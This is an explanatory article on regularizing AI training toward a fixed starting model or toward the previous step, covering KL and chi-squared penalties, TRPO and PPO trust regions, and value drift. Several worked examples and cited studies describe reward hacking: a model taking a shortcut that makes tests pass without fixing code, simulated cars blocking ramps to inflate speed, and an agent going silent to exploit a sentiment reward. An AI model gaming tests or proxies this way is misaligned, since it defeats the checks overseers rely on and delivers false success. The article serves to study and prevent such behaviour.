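# Regularizing against the starting point or against the previous step in AI alignment

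## What a regularizer measures distance from

In machine learning, a regularizer is a penalty or constraint that designers add to an objective to keep the result close to some reference. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, uses regularizers to restrain a system as it pursues a goal that the designers could specify only roughly. The reference can be fixed or stepwise. A fixed reference stays where the designers set it at the start. It might be the original model, or the world as it would have been if the system had never acted. A stepwise reference moves with the system, so the regularizer measures only the latest change. The two references usually coincide on the first step but can be far apart after a thousand steps.

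### The penalized objective

Most of these methods share one form:

objective = reward − weight × distance from the reference

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), a textbook on training language models with people's judgments, Lambert writes the regularized reward as r = r_θ − λ·r_reg, where r_θ is the score from a learned reward model, r_reg is the regularizing term and λ is its weight. If λ is zero, only the reward model's score counts, and if λ is very large, the system stays at its reference almost regardless of that score.

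Training changes a system's policy, which is the rule, usually a probability distribution, that it uses to choose actions or responses. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training shifts probability towards responses that earn a high reward.

Holding this process back makes sense because the reward is a proxy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which captures what the designers want but which nobody can compute, from the proxy reward used in training. The proxy may be a model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses, a rule that checks the final answer, or a second language model acting as judge.

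A proxy can work well in the setting it was designed for and be useless elsewhere. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a few autonomous cars to ease traffic in a simulator. The true goal was a short total commute, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the trained cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward (negative commute time, in thousands) fell from −2.28 for human-like driving to −57.38. With a penalty on distance from the human-like policy, the best version reached −1.15, close to the −0.93 achieved by training on the true reward.

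Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound this kind of error. The gap between the proxy objective and the true one is at most ε × √(1 + χ²), where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data and χ² measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that data. If ε is 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, the gap is at most 0.05 for a policy that has not moved and at most 0.5 at χ² = 99, though the real error may be much smaller. The bound measures distance from the reward model's training data, which stays fixed unless someone collects new judgments and refits the model. A policy that takes only small steps can still move far from that data if it takes enough of them, which is the basic case for a fixed reference.

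### KL divergence, penalties and limits

The usual measure of distance between policies is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which expresses in units called nats how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference policy Q gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new policy P gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the order matters. Penalties in RLHF usually put the new policy first. In that order, as Lambert explains, the penalty is large when the new model often produces what the reference would hardly ever produce. The penalty is much smaller when the new model stops giving an answer that the reference often gives. For a policy that always answers A, it is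 only ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

Suppose answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0. The reference policy then averages 0.5 and the new one 0.9. With a weight β of 1 on the divergence, the new policy scores 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53, slightly more than the reference policy's 0.5. With β = 2 it scores only 0.16. But if the reward for A rises to 10, the new policy scores higher even at β = 2, by 8.3 to 5. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes β as a price on movement away from the reference, and a large enough reward will outweigh the penalty at any β. A hard limit of 0.2 nats, by contrast, would rule out the 90/10 policy however large the reward.

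According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models set a target for the KL divergence instead of fixing the penalty coefficient β. A controller raised β when the measured divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2 per cent at a time.

### Displacement, step size and path length

Saying that a method "limits change" leaves open which change. Picture a walker on a line who starts at zero. Displacement is the distance between where the walker is now and where the walk began. Path length is the sum of the sizes of all the steps, whatever their direction. The size of one step is a separate matter again, and a rule can restrict any of these:

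- A rule that no step may exceed 1 permits a displacement of 100 after 100 steps, and of 1,000 after 1,000.
- A rope of length 5, tied to the starting post, never permits a displacement of more than 5, however long the walk.
- A total allowance of 20 steps, each of at most 1, permits a displacement of at most 20. It also runs out for a walker who paces back and forth and ends at zero.

A regularizer with a fixed reference, such as the starting model, acts on the total distance the model has moved. Designers can cap that distance or apply a penalty that grows with it. A regularizer that measures from the previous step acts only on the size of each step.

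KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so displacement can exceed path length, which is impossible on a line. Moving the probability of answer A from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a divergence of 0.08 nats, and moving it from 0.7 to 0.9 gives another 0.12. These add up to 0.20, but the divergence between start and finish is 0.37. Adding up the divergences of single updates can therefore badly understate how far a policy has moved.

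*CriticHack* (2026) tests image-based rewards for training robots. Its learning algorithm adjusts the learning rate to hit a set KL divergence at each update. This controls the size of each step but does little to determine where the policy ends up, so the researchers also measured how far each finished policy was from the initial one. The distances were too similar to explain why some rewards produced better robots than others.

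Large steps can also cancel out. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) tracked a language model's internal representations through seven rounds of training on successive tasks. In one arm, which stored new knowledge in a lookup table, the representations of mathematical text ended 26 per cent away from where they had started. The squared changes of the individual rounds summed to 0.48, so the steps themselves added up to at least 69 per cent. Each round had largely undone the one before. A limit on path length would have counted all of this movement, while a limit on distance from the starting point would have counted only the 26 per cent.

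### Where the choice of reference arises

Three families of alignment methods face the choice, and they do not all compare the same kind of thing.

| Family | Fixed reference | Stepwise reference | What is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy training | The starting model | The policy just before the update, or the recent copy that generated the training data | Action probabilities |
| Impact measures | The world had the agent done nothing since the start of the episode | The world had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only | States of the world |
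| Quantilizers | A trusted distribution of actions, set once | A distribution refitted each round to the system's own last output | Action probabilities |

In policy training, the formula can stay the same while the reference changes. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, keeps the older objective, a measure of improvement minus β times a KL divergence, but measures the divergence from the sampler, the recent copy of the model that produced the training data, so the method needs no separate reference model. Recent practice has moved the same way. Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large language models from 2026, dropped the penalty against the starting model, and that developers of tool-using models now worry mainly about drift from the sampler. The reasons are numerical stability and faster learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.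 Lambert considers rewards from such checks much less prone to over-optimization than learned rewards, so the trend is only weak evidence that moving away from the starting model is harmless when the reward comes from a model of human preferences.

Impact measures penalize an agent for changing its surroundings. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the general formula as a specified reward minus a weight times the deviation between the actual state of the world and a baseline state. The designer computes the baseline from either the initial state or the previous state.

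A quantilizer uses a utility function to rank actions drawn from a base distribution, then picks at random from the top fraction q. It needs no penalty term because sampling this way already limits how far it can move from the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a base distribution of human actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. That reference is fixed, but it becomes stepwise if the designers train each new base distribution on what the last quantilizer did.

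Closeness in action probabilities does not guarantee closeness in outcomes, which is why the last column of the table matters. Laidlaw and colleagues show this with a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward favours saving money on insulin. At each decision, the trained policy was only a little more likely than the base policy to give slightly less insulin, but the effects accumulated until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. In their experiments, a KL penalty on action probabilities left patients no better off than the base policy did (−73.4 against −72.6 on the true measure, in thousands), while a KL penalty on the distribution of states and actions that the policy reaches brought the figure to −48.9. Both penalties used a fixed reference, so the accumulation did not come from a reference that moved with the policy.

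### Drift and value creep

Drift is displacement that builds up over many steps. Value creep is drift in what a system pursues or favours, through steps that are each too small for a check on single steps to catch. Suppose a model takes side A of a contested question in 50% of its answers, and each round of training raises that share by one percentage point. A reviewer compares each version with the previous one and flags any change of two points or more. The reviewer never flags a change, yet after forty rounds the model takes side A in 90% of its answers. No single round moves the policy by more than 0.0006 nats, but the divergence from the original is 0.37 nats, as in the earlier example. A reviewer comparing each version with the original would have flagged the change in the second round.

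Whether real systems creep like this is an empirical question. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an initially aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed but unreliable tests. They think this is probably false for current language-model agents but leave the question open for more powerful ones.

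Drift is not always a fault. The definition in LessWrong's *Value drift* includes people whose beliefs evolve through personal growth. Training is often meant to move a model away from its starting point, and a weak reference can then hold it back. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference policy limits how well the system can do on the true reward. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that when an already improved language model was trained further, regularizing it towards the original base model made performance fall rapidly. *ARMOR* instead used the best model so far as the reference.

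Distance between behaviours also does not directly measure distance between values. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on unfamiliar reasoning tasks drift in the language they use, and proved that no finite bound on this drift exists. A model could have a high KL divergence because it reasons in strange wording, yet still pursue the same ends. The opposite case, in which values change but the divergence stays low, is more worrying. A policy that behaves as before except on one prompt in a million, where it always takes an action to which the reference gave a probability of 1 per cent, has an average divergence of about 0.000005 nats.

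Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) try to measure values more directly in *Value Drifts*. They put 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics to language models at intervals during training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They treat values as latent and infer them from these stances. Drift is the change in each stance's share between the start and end of a training phase, so it is a displacement. When one small Llama model was fine-tuned on chat transcripts, its neutral share on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the training steps.

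## A KL penalty against the starting model

With π for the policy in training, π₀ for the starting policy and r(y) for the reward of response y, RLHF usually maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where E averages over responses drawn from π. The starting policy is typically the model as it stood after fine-tuning on example answers. Real training averages J over many prompts, but one prompt is enough to see how the penalty works.

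### The best policy and two bounds

The policy that maximizes J is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each response's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves this in a few lines. Putting the formula for π* into the definition of KL(π‖π*) gives ln Z − J(π)/β, and rearranging gives

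J(π) = β · (ln Z − KL(π‖π*))

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. For any other policy, J is lower by β times that policy's KL divergence from π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula for π* as Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Now suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R. Two bounds follow:

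- **KL(π*‖π₀) ≤ R/β.** The starting policy has no divergence from itself, so it scores its own average reward, which is at least 0. The best policy must score at least as much. Its average reward is at most R, so β times its divergence is at most R too.
- **π*(y) ≤ exp(R/β) · π₀(y).** The factor exp(r(y)/β) is at most exp(R/β). Z is an average of such factors, none of them below 1, so dividing by Z cannot make the result larger.

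Neither bound depends on the number of training steps. The bound on divergence also holds for a run stopped halfway, and for a network that cannot represent π* exactly, as long as the policy scores at least as well on J as the starting model. The bound on single responses holds only at the optimum, since a policy can exceed it on one response during training and return within it later.

Both bounds assume that the training code optimizes J as written. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, found that the popular algorithm GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) does not quite do so. It estimates the KL term on responses from a slightly older copy of the policy but leaves out the weights that would correct for the difference. Its updates therefore do not, in general, follow the gradient of the intended objective,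 and a run may settle on a policy other than π*.

### A shortcut that starts at 1%

Suppose a prompt asks a model to repair a program, and the reward is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The task is too hard for the model, so every honest attempt earns 0. The only response that earns 1 is a shortcut that makes the tests pass without repairing anything. The starting model takes this shortcut 1% of the time.

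With β = 0.5, the shortcut's factor is exp(1/0.5) ≈ 7.39, and the factor for everything else is 1. Z is then 0.01 × 7.39 + 0.99 ≈ 1.064, so the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.0739/1.064, or 6.9%.

| Shortcut's share | Average reward | KL from the start (nats) | J at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (start) | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 6.9% (optimum) | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.031 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.43 | −0.014 |
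| 50% | 0.500 | 1.61 | −0.307 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 4.61 | −1.303 |

A small step towards the shortcut raises J when the shortcut's probability is below 6.9% and lowers J when it is above 6.9%, so a run that has reached 6.9% stays there however long training continues. The general bounds allow a divergence of up to 2 nats and an increase in the shortcut's probability by a factor of up to 7.39. Here the divergence is far below its limit, but the probability is close to its limit.

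The larger β is relative to the reward, the more the penalty protects against the shortcut. At β = 0.25 the optimal model takes the shortcut 36% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it does so 99.6% of the time. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. The starting probability also matters. At β = 0.5, a shortcut that starts at 10% ends at 45%, and one that starts at 50% ends at 88%. For this reason, Dymetman considers β hard to interpret. A designer who wants 90% of answers to pass a checker needs β = 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time, but β = 0.45 if it passes half the time. He suggests choosing the target rate first and calculating β from it.

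### True reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how true reward changes as divergence from the starting model grows, made on models of the GPT-3 generation. The researchers could not afford enough human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. They then used the 6-billion-parameter model to score the results.

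As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the true score followed d · (a − b · ln d), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are fitted coefficients. Under best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, it followed d · (a − b · d). The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more training comparisons made the decline milder. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

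Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the true score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger β made the run settle earlier on the same curve, so the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. It even widened the gap between proxy and true score. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, but it fits the shortcut example. A run without a penalty passes through 6.9% on its way to 100%, and someone who stopped it there would get much the same policy as the penalty produces, but they would have to notice when to stop.

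Gao and colleagues note that their learning algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), already discourages large moves away from a recent policy. This slowed divergence from the starting model and seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty against that model, though they did not know why. They also estimated that if designers cover the same distance d in k rounds and refit the reward model on fresh judgments before each, the true score should rise by b · d · ln k. This assumes that the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up across rounds.

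*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the same reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL budget K and the logarithm of the number of comparisons M. The fit explains 97 to 99% of the variance.

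Their theoretical model assumes that the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve. A response z standard deviations above average then has a probability of roughly exp(−z²/2), so a policy that always gives such responses diverges from the starting model by about z²/2 nats. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of those is only about √(2 · ln 2M) standard deviations above average, so divergence beyond about ln 2M nats brings no further gain. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

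### When a tiny divergence permits a useless policy

The two bounds assume that rewards have a ceiling, but learned reward models often have none. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies might be no more useful than the starting model.

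Suppose an error in the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so that errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion responses from the starting model. A policy that produces such errors in 1% of its responses gains at least 10 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the starting model. A policy that produces errors above a million needs them in only one of every 100,000 responses to gain the same 10, and its KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. The other 99,999 responses are what the starting model would have written. If the tail fell exponentially, as exp(−t), either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

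For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so the formula for π* no longer defines a policy. Capping the reward makes Z finite. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K nats can change the average of a reward between 0 and R by at most R · √(K/2), which at 0.0003 nats is about 1% of R. But capping has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would lose its incentive to care about huge gains and losses.

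Training will not necessarily find these useless policies, even though they exist. Kwa and colleagues think a plain penalty would more likely let reward and divergence grow together, and that the danger is greater when designers cap the divergence or steer it to a target. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found scores close to a bell curve. An automated search for text that the larger model scores highly found little to exploit, though it covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Using the best text it found in 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. In the 2026 results of Aouad and colleagues, true reward kept growing with the KL budget, which is indirect evidence that optimization was not mainly exploiting heavy-tailed errors.

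Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit. Light tails alone do not guarantee this. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because responses with inflated scores also tend to be worse.

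### A reference that only imitates people

The starting model only approximates what people would write, so a penalty against it measures distance from that approximation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the gap between the model and people matters most in situations the training data never covered. An imitator with limited data cannot rule out actions that people would never take in those situations, so it gives them some probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. If the 1% in the shortcut example comes from this uncertainty, the penalty at β = 0.5 permits a 6.9% rate of something no demonstrator would ever do. The divergence from the imitator is 0.077 nats, even though the divergence from people is infinite.

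The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to write down. For every hypothesis of the form "people act like this", there is another of the form "people act like this until event E, and then maximize reward". If E has never happened, both fit the data equally well. If the added clause takes n bits to write, the imitator must give the longer hypothesis at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original. A policy that waits for E and then maximizes reward therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 0.69 × n nats, however long it runs after E. For a 20-bit clause, that is about 14 nats. By comparison, an agent that can earn a reward of 1 per step for 1,000 steps has R = 1,000, so at β = 0.5 its R/β bound is 2,000 nats.

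More data would help very slowly. Simple unprecedented events become rarer as the data grows, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token (a word or part of one). Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and with a larger penalty the agent never learned anything. They then built a hard limit into the policy, allowing 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing at all. A silent student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once the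 teacher had gone silent, each further empty reply added almost no KL divergence. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat version's 89% of the time, and to the 10-nat version's 85% of the time.

A policy that stays within 10 nats of the starting model can turn something that happens once in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, so the trained policy probably diverged more from real human behavior than from the model of it. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations under the same total limit, so Cohen and colleagues advise designers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. The experiment does not confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian and the silence was simple for reasons unrelated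 to its high reward.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, this reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy close to the reference is at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model.

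### A chi-squared penalty

Another remedy keeps the starting policy as the reference but replaces KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become, whereas χ² divergence grows with the ratio itself. In the shortcut example, moving from 6.9% to 50% and then to 100% raises the KL divergence from 0.08 to 1.6 and 4.6, but raises the χ² divergence from 0.36 to 24 and 99. The heavy-tailed policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a χ² divergence of about 100 million. The average reward cannot move by more than √χ² times its standard deviation under the starting policy, so whenever that standard deviation is finite, a policy cannot gain arbitrarily large reward while keeping its χ² divergence small.

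Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee about true reward from this divergence. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Measuring both gains from the base policy, in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, the proxy must improve by more than 0.8 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. The χ² term compares the states and actions the two policies reach, because the same authors prove that closeness in action probabilities alone gives almost no such guarantee. The formula also requires a positive r, so the guarantee does not apply if a proxy rewards only a harmful shortcut, which makes r negative.

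Their experiments favour χ² by modest margins. In a chat task where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, the best KL penalty 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, and the KL result varied by 0.27 between runs. Training without any penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With the simulated insulin controller, χ² on states and actions reached −47.6, against −48.9 for KL. In a simulated pandemic, a KL penalty on states did best (−10.24, against −10.68 for χ²). A later bound by Tang and colleagues also depends on χ², which gives the theory some support. The practical drawback is that, outside chat, designers must train a second network to estimate how far apart the two policies' states are.

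### Faults kept, discoveries blocked

All these proposals keep the system near where it started, which is also the main objection to them. Under the optimal policy, two responses with equal reward have the same relative probability as they did under the starting model. For example, if the starting model gives a correct answer in a condescending tone nine times as often as in a friendly one, and the reward ignores tone, the ratio stays at nine to one whatever β is.

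The penalty also treats a discovery exactly like a shortcut. Suppose the starting model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts. At β = 0.5, the optimal model finds it about seven times in a million. Raising that rate to 90% would require a β of about 0.06, and at that value a shortcut that the starting model takes 1% of the time would be taken more than 99.99% of the time.

In 2025, developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that the restriction is unnecessary because such training moves the model far from its start anyway. This justifies dropping the penalty only if the model moves in a good direction. The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 30 points with plain GRPO to 50, but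 the paper's breakdown of the gain lists five other changes and not the removal of the penalty.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, make a better case for dropping the penalty. It keeps the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, but a program that compares the final answer with the known solution stays accurate however far the policy moves, so they set β to zero. That also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. The large 2026 models that Lambert describes are also trained without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues kept a penalty but updated its reference from time to time, so that the policy could move away from its starting point.

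The strength of this case depends on how far the designers can trust the reward. For learned rewards, the law of Aouad and colleagues roughly implies that more divergence is worth allowing when the reward model is trained on more comparisons. An exact checker would need no limit, but real checkers make mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested programs that verify mathematical answers and found that they reject some correct ones. Adding a language model as a second judge recovered about 3 percentage points of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were right. That accuracy was measured on a fixed set of responses, none of which came from a model trained against the checker.

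Even a very small penalty affects which policy is best. As β approaches zero, the best policy becomes the starting model restricted to answers the checker accepts, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If 2% of the starting model's accepted answers to a prompt are wrong, 2% of the best policy's answers are wrong too. When β is exactly zero, a policy that gives only wrongly accepted answers earns the same full reward as one that is always right. Dymetman cautions that real networks often cannot represent the restricted model and tend to collapse onto a few accepted answers instead. If the shortcut is the only response to a prompt that passes, the best policy takes it 100% of the time, whether the penalty is vanishingly small or absent.

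## Limits on each update and how they add up

Developers who drop the penalty against the starting model usually still limit how far each update may move the policy from the previous one. This limit is called a trust region. Its main purpose is to keep the training data relevant, because data from a recent policy predict the value of a new policy only if the two behave alike.

### Why data predict only nearby policies

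Suppose an agent can make two edits to a program. Leaving the program alone earns a reward of 1. Either edit by itself makes the program faster and earns 2, but the two together crash it and earn −10. The current policy hardly ever makes either edit, so its data contain some attempts with one edit, which earn 1 more than no edit, but almost none with both.

If a new policy makes each edit with probability α, the gain predicted from the data is 2α, but the real gain is 2α − 13α². At α = 0.05, the predicted gain is 0.10 and the real gain is about 0.07, so the update is still worth making. At α = 0.5, the predicted gain is 1, but the agent loses 2.25. The error grows with the square of α because a crash requires two departures from the old policy.

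### The bound behind TRPO

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, a training method based on this idea. TRPO measures a policy by V, its average total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average in the same state. To predict how much a new policy would gain, TRPO averages the advantages of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visited. This prediction is accurate for very small changes, but it does not account for the different states that the new policy will reach.

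In 2002 Kakade and Langford had bounded the resulting error for one kind of update, a mixture that follows the old policy with probability 1 − α and some other policy with probability α. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any update:

V(new) ≥ V(old) + predicted gain − α² · 4γA_max/(1 − γ)²

A_max is the size of the largest advantage, and α is now the total variation distance between the two policies in the state where they differ most. Total variation is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies that have no action in common.

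The proof uses the same reasoning as the two edits. Two policies at distance α can be paired so that they choose the same action with probability 1 − α at each step. The predicted gain accounts for the first time they differ, so only a second difference causes an error. The probability of two differences is of order α². KL divergence is never smaller than α², so the bound also holds with the largest KL divergence in place of α².

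If the new policy equals the old one, the right-hand side is V(old). The policy that maximizes the right-hand side must therefore be at least as good as the old one, and a series of such updates never lowers the reward. But V is the reward used in training, so when that reward is a proxy, the theorem guarantees only that the proxy never falls.

Taken literally, the bound allows only tiny steps. At γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 39,600 · A_max · α², while the predicted gain is at most 200 · A_max · α. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only when α is below about 0.005, meaning the policy changes at most about 0.5% of its choices in any state.

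For this reason, TRPO replaces the penalty with a hard limit δ on KL(old‖new), averaged over the states in the data. In experiments with simulated robots that learned to swim, hop and walk, Schulman and colleagues set δ to 0.01 nats. That allows an average α of up to 0.07, about 14 times the largest value the bound can certify. TRPO nevertheless tended to improve steadily and learned every gait. A similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient never learned to hop or walk forwards. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved a worst-case limit on how much reward one such update can lose, which depends on δ. This loss limit applies to each update separately, so the permitted losses add up over a run.

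### Clipping in PPO

TRPO needs costly calculations to enforce its limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed a cheaper substitute, PPO. For each sampled action, PPO computes ρ, the action's new probability divided by its old one, and then maximizes the average of

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the action's estimated advantage and ε is typically 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

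If an action has a probability of 0.30 and a positive advantage, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.36 and then stays flat, so there is no incentive to raise it further. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability ends at 0.24. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the objective leaves the ratio unclipped, so training can still correct it.

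After several passes over the data, the new policy becomes the old policy for the next update, and every ratio returns to 1. The probability of a response can therefore rise from 1% to 100% in 26 updates without any ratio exceeding 1.2.

Schulman and colleagues compared the alternatives on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping scored 0.82, and the best KL penalty against the previous policy scored 0.74. With no limit, the score was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did far worse than the random policy.

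Clipping does not strictly enforce its limit. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that all ratios equal 1 at the first gradient step after new data arrive, so nothing is clipped and that step can move the policy arbitrarily far.

Clipping also removes the incentive to move the policy further out of range, but it doesn't pull the policy back. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that the gradient from other samples can push an out-of-range ratio even further out. The condition for this held in 25 to 45% of the samples they checked, depending on the task. They saw ratios above 4 on almost all tasks, although the limit was 1.2.

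They also prove that limiting the sampled action's ratio does not limit the KL divergence. Suppose a policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contain only A. An update to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 leaves A's ratio at 1, but C has become impossible, so KL(old‖new) is infinite. In their version of PPO, the KL divergence triggers the clipping, and the objective then falls if the policy moves further away. They report that this version learns faster and reaches higher rewards.

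*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) makes the fair counterpoint that TRPO's guarantee rests on total variation, not KL divergence. If every action's ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation is at most 0.1. But PPO computes the ratio only for sampled actions, and in the example above the total variation is 0.2 even though A's ratio has not changed.

In tuned runs, the average step is small even when the ratio limit is broken or removed. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with TRPO and two versions of PPO. All three methods broke the ratio limit but kept the average KL divergence between successive policies low. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed clipping and still found small divergences on all eight robot tasks tested. The low learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the network's parameters, was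 enough to keep the divergences small.

### Trust regions for language models

TRPO's bound becomes useless for language models, because their training normally has no discounting. At γ = 1 the subtracted term is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive two replacements for responses of at most T tokens and rewards between −R and R:

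V(new) − V(old) ≥ predicted gain − 2R · T(T − 1) · α²

V(new) − V(old) ≥ predicted gain − 4R · S

Here α is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token probabilities at any point in any response. S is the total variation summed over all the tokens of a response, then averaged over responses from the old policy.

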